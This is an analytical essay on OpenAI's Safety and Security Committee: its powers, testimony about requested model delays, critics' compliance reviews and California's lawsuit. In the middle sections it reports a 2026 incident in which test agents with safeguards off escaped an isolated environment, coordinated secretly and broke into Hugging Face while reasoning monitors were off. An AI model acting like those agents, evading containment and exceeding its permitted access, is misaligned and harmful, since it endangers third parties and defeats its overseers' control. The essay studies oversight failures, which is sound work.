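OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the longest public record of any safety committee at an AI developer, but nothing in it is as informative as the second invented entry. Outsiders must assemble the record from company announcements, trial testimony, critics' research and a state's lawsuit, which are not equally trustworthy. The biggest gap is what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026.

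### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. According to OpenAI (2024), the four directors on the committee were Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

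The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's safety processes. The company published the resulting recommendations on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices*. Some, such as looking for "more ways to share and explain our safety work", were too vague to check later. The most concrete one made the committee an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter. The new membership did not include Altman, Taylor or the five employees. The day before the update, the directors had signed the unpublished consent that defines the committee's authority.

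Altman's departure from the committee solved its most obvious problem, which was that he had been reviewing decisions he was responsible for. But the committee also lost the people who worked on the models every day, so it came to depend more on briefings. OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for its o1 model, but not what the members thought of them, which is about as much as an audit committee report reveals.

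### Two requested delays

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying a model. He reported no pushback.

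Testimony at a trial is more reliable than a press release because the other side's lawyers can challenge it. Still, Kolter was describing his own committee, at a trial where it helped OpenAI to show that the nonprofit had real power. If he was right, the committee is not purely ceremonial, since delaying a model usually costs money. His remark about other delays also fits Turley and Zaman's view that much of a committee's influence is informal, and a count of the committee's votes would have missed most of what he described.

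The quoted testimony does not identify the models, the reasons for the delays or their length. The delays could have been two-day waits for test results or two-month waits over dangerous capabilities. Kolter also spoke of requests, whereas the 2025 agreement lets the committee require a halt. If managers agreed both times, it is still unknown what would happen if they refused. They may have agreed because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

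### What staff noticed before the intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The committee's power to stop a release was of little use, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents found ways to message one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of help with the test. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain.

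Most of the dates come from a technical report published on 26 August and OpenAI's summary of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were messaging one another | On-call staff, who advised that they did not need to stop the test |
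| 5–7 July | A second alert revealed that agents had taken control of a shared internal system; OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing | Security staff, whose leaders did not know about the messaging |
| 11–16 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it to the attack | OpenAI's security team |
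| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The committee, at the latest |

OpenAI accepts some of the blame. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary uses the harsher "should have". OpenAI also admits that its automatic monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

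Executives may have been warned even earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but it relied on the employees, who spoke anonymously, for its claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

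### When the committee found out

The earliest public sign of the committee's involvement is a statement of 21 July in which OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls. The committee was also overseeing the company's review of the incident. The word "regularly" suggests that its members had heard about the incident at least slightly earlier, perhaps as soon as OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. The statement does not show whether they knew about the events of May, June or early July.

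OpenAI's August summary does not mention the committee. Not For Private Gain had seen both the summary and the technical report but could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

The committee probably didn't know about the agents' message board. This is an inference from the fact that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents were unaware of it in early July, and so could hardly have explained it to directors. The on-call staff apparently settled the matter themselves on 27 June. If so, the warning stopped well below the directors, as some warnings did at BP, and Kolter's right to see the business directors' papers would not have helped.

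If the committee did know, it should explain why it let the tests resume on 7 July. If it heard nothing, it needs a rule about which incidents staff must report to it, and how quickly. If it heard and did not object, it may need different members, or more time and expert help. The committee could make clear which of these happened in a sentence or two of an annual report.

The employees' emails also leave it unclear whether staff can reach the committee without going through executives. An ordinary email to an executive might not count as a report under SB 53's whistleblowing rules, so directors might never see it.

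Staff may also be afraid to speak up. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported on a dispute over the dismissal of people involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Whoever is right, researchers who saw this might hesitate to take a concern to a director.

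### Pauses with no named decision-maker

After the incident, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios also reported that much of the work on Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. OpenAI had determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

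It is unclear what part the committee played in any of these costly decisions. When OpenAI announces that it has paused training, the committee may have insisted on the pause, approved a proposal from managers or merely received a briefing. The August summary describes the first pause without mentioning the committee. Managers might pause training after a public embarrassment even if there were no committee, so a pause that the committee forced on reluctant managers would be much better evidence that its oversight works.

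OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe ones, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test went on because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not say whether anyone would have to tell the committee.

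### What the critics found

Not For Private Gain's assessment, written in early September 2026 by five authors from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, went through 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. The authors consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, so they are not neutral, but they give OpenAI credit in several places. They judged that it had met 5 commitments and presumed that it had met another 8, mostly because they had no evidence either way. They called only three "potentially noncompliant". The verdicts that bear most directly on the committee were:

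| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed met | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the business's board | Presumed met | Kolter is still in the role |
| It can halt a release | Met | Kolter's testimony |
| The business gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No public evidence of dedicated oversight staff |
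| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | No appointment yet |
| The business reports publicly every year | To be determined | No report yet |

The critics' finding on staff is the most worrying, because the committee's members are all part-time. The critics found that the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but they could find nobody whose job was to help oversee the business. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. The business may also lend the committee analysts without announcing it. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people work for the committee.

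At the time, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the business's board. The critics said six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six was D'Angelo, whom OpenAI had named to the safety committee in 2024. His company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer.

Even a director who serves only the nonprofit works for an organisation that gains financially when the business grows. The Not For Private Gain coalition noted in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the business's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and feared that this could bias the committee towards speed. The directors' duty to consider only the mission partly guards against this, but a director could still justify favouring speed on the grounds that the money would pay for medical research, which is also part of the nonprofit's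 work.

Some of the critics' best-documented complaints concern OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It calls for a review at least once a year, but OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring. It does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI also left the safeguards for "Critical" models to a later update, which was supposed to come before any model reached that level. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but it then rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking without having made the update.

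In 2024 OpenAI had said that the committee would approve its safety framework, so the committee may share responsibility for the lapse. (A yearly review that led to no changes would technically have been enough.)

OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. California can seek penalties if OpenAI violates it. The critics call it a weaker version that largely covers models deployed outside the company, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. The Hugging Face intrusion began with an internal model, so the rules that the state can most easily enforce may not cover the kind of testing that went wrong.

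The critics asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first annual report:

1. what counts as a "safety and security" decision;
2. how and when the committee has used its authority, including in the decisions that led to the intrusion and over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon;
3. what money, staff and access to technology the committee receives, with some figures;
4. how it learned of safety incidents, and what it did about them;
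5. how directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting duties;
6. how OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead;
7. whether the nonprofit's and the committee's powers would survive a public sale of shares;
8. how the business decides which of its directors are independent.

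They also want OpenAI to publish the 2024 consent. Information on the first four topics would come close to a committee report. OpenAI could address most of them without revealing anything useful to an attacker, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave them out.

### Christiano's appointment and the annual report

OpenAI soon dealt with one of the criticisms. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director with no seat on the business's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will attend the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government job, he will recuse himself from matters involving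 OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, calls this "the bare minimum", because only 2 of the nonprofit's 11 directors now have no seat on the business's board. The appointment looks better for the committee itself. If its other members are the same as in 2024, two of the five are not on the business's board, and both are AI researchers. Members who sit on both boards could still outvote them. Christiano's expertise should make it harder for managers to dismiss the committee's technical questions, but he cannot do the work of a staff. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November may do part of that work.

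OpenAI has apparently not published the annual report on its mission that it promised in the 2025 agreement. There was none when the critics wrote in September, and there seems to have been no news coverage of one by 4 December 2026, more than a year after the agreement. OpenAI may have released it quietly. It could also argue that a duty to report "at least annually" gives it until the end of the year, so the delay is not clearly a breach. So far, there is no known report to compare with the committee's duties.

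### The investigations by California and the FTC

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the intrusion in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, on 14 October. The FTC wants documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The demands do not mean the FTC has found a violation.

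California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that there had been more than 80 losses of control. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

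No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying when AI agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

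The dispute is a bad sign for the 2025 agreement. Bonta announced the agreement in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying that his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Quarterly meetings with senior people from the business gave his office better access than almost any other outsider had. He now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the right to regular meetings did not get the state the facts it needed. Bonta also brought the case under general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, which he could have used against a company with no safety committee.

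The lawsuit could still reveal more about the committee than OpenAI's announcements have. The two sides seem to disagree about how the company discovered the attack. Bonta says OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face informed it, while OpenAI has said that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Because the nonprofit is a defendant, the state can ask for emails and minutes showing when the committee first heard about the agents and what its members did next. But a settlement could end the case before any of those records become public.
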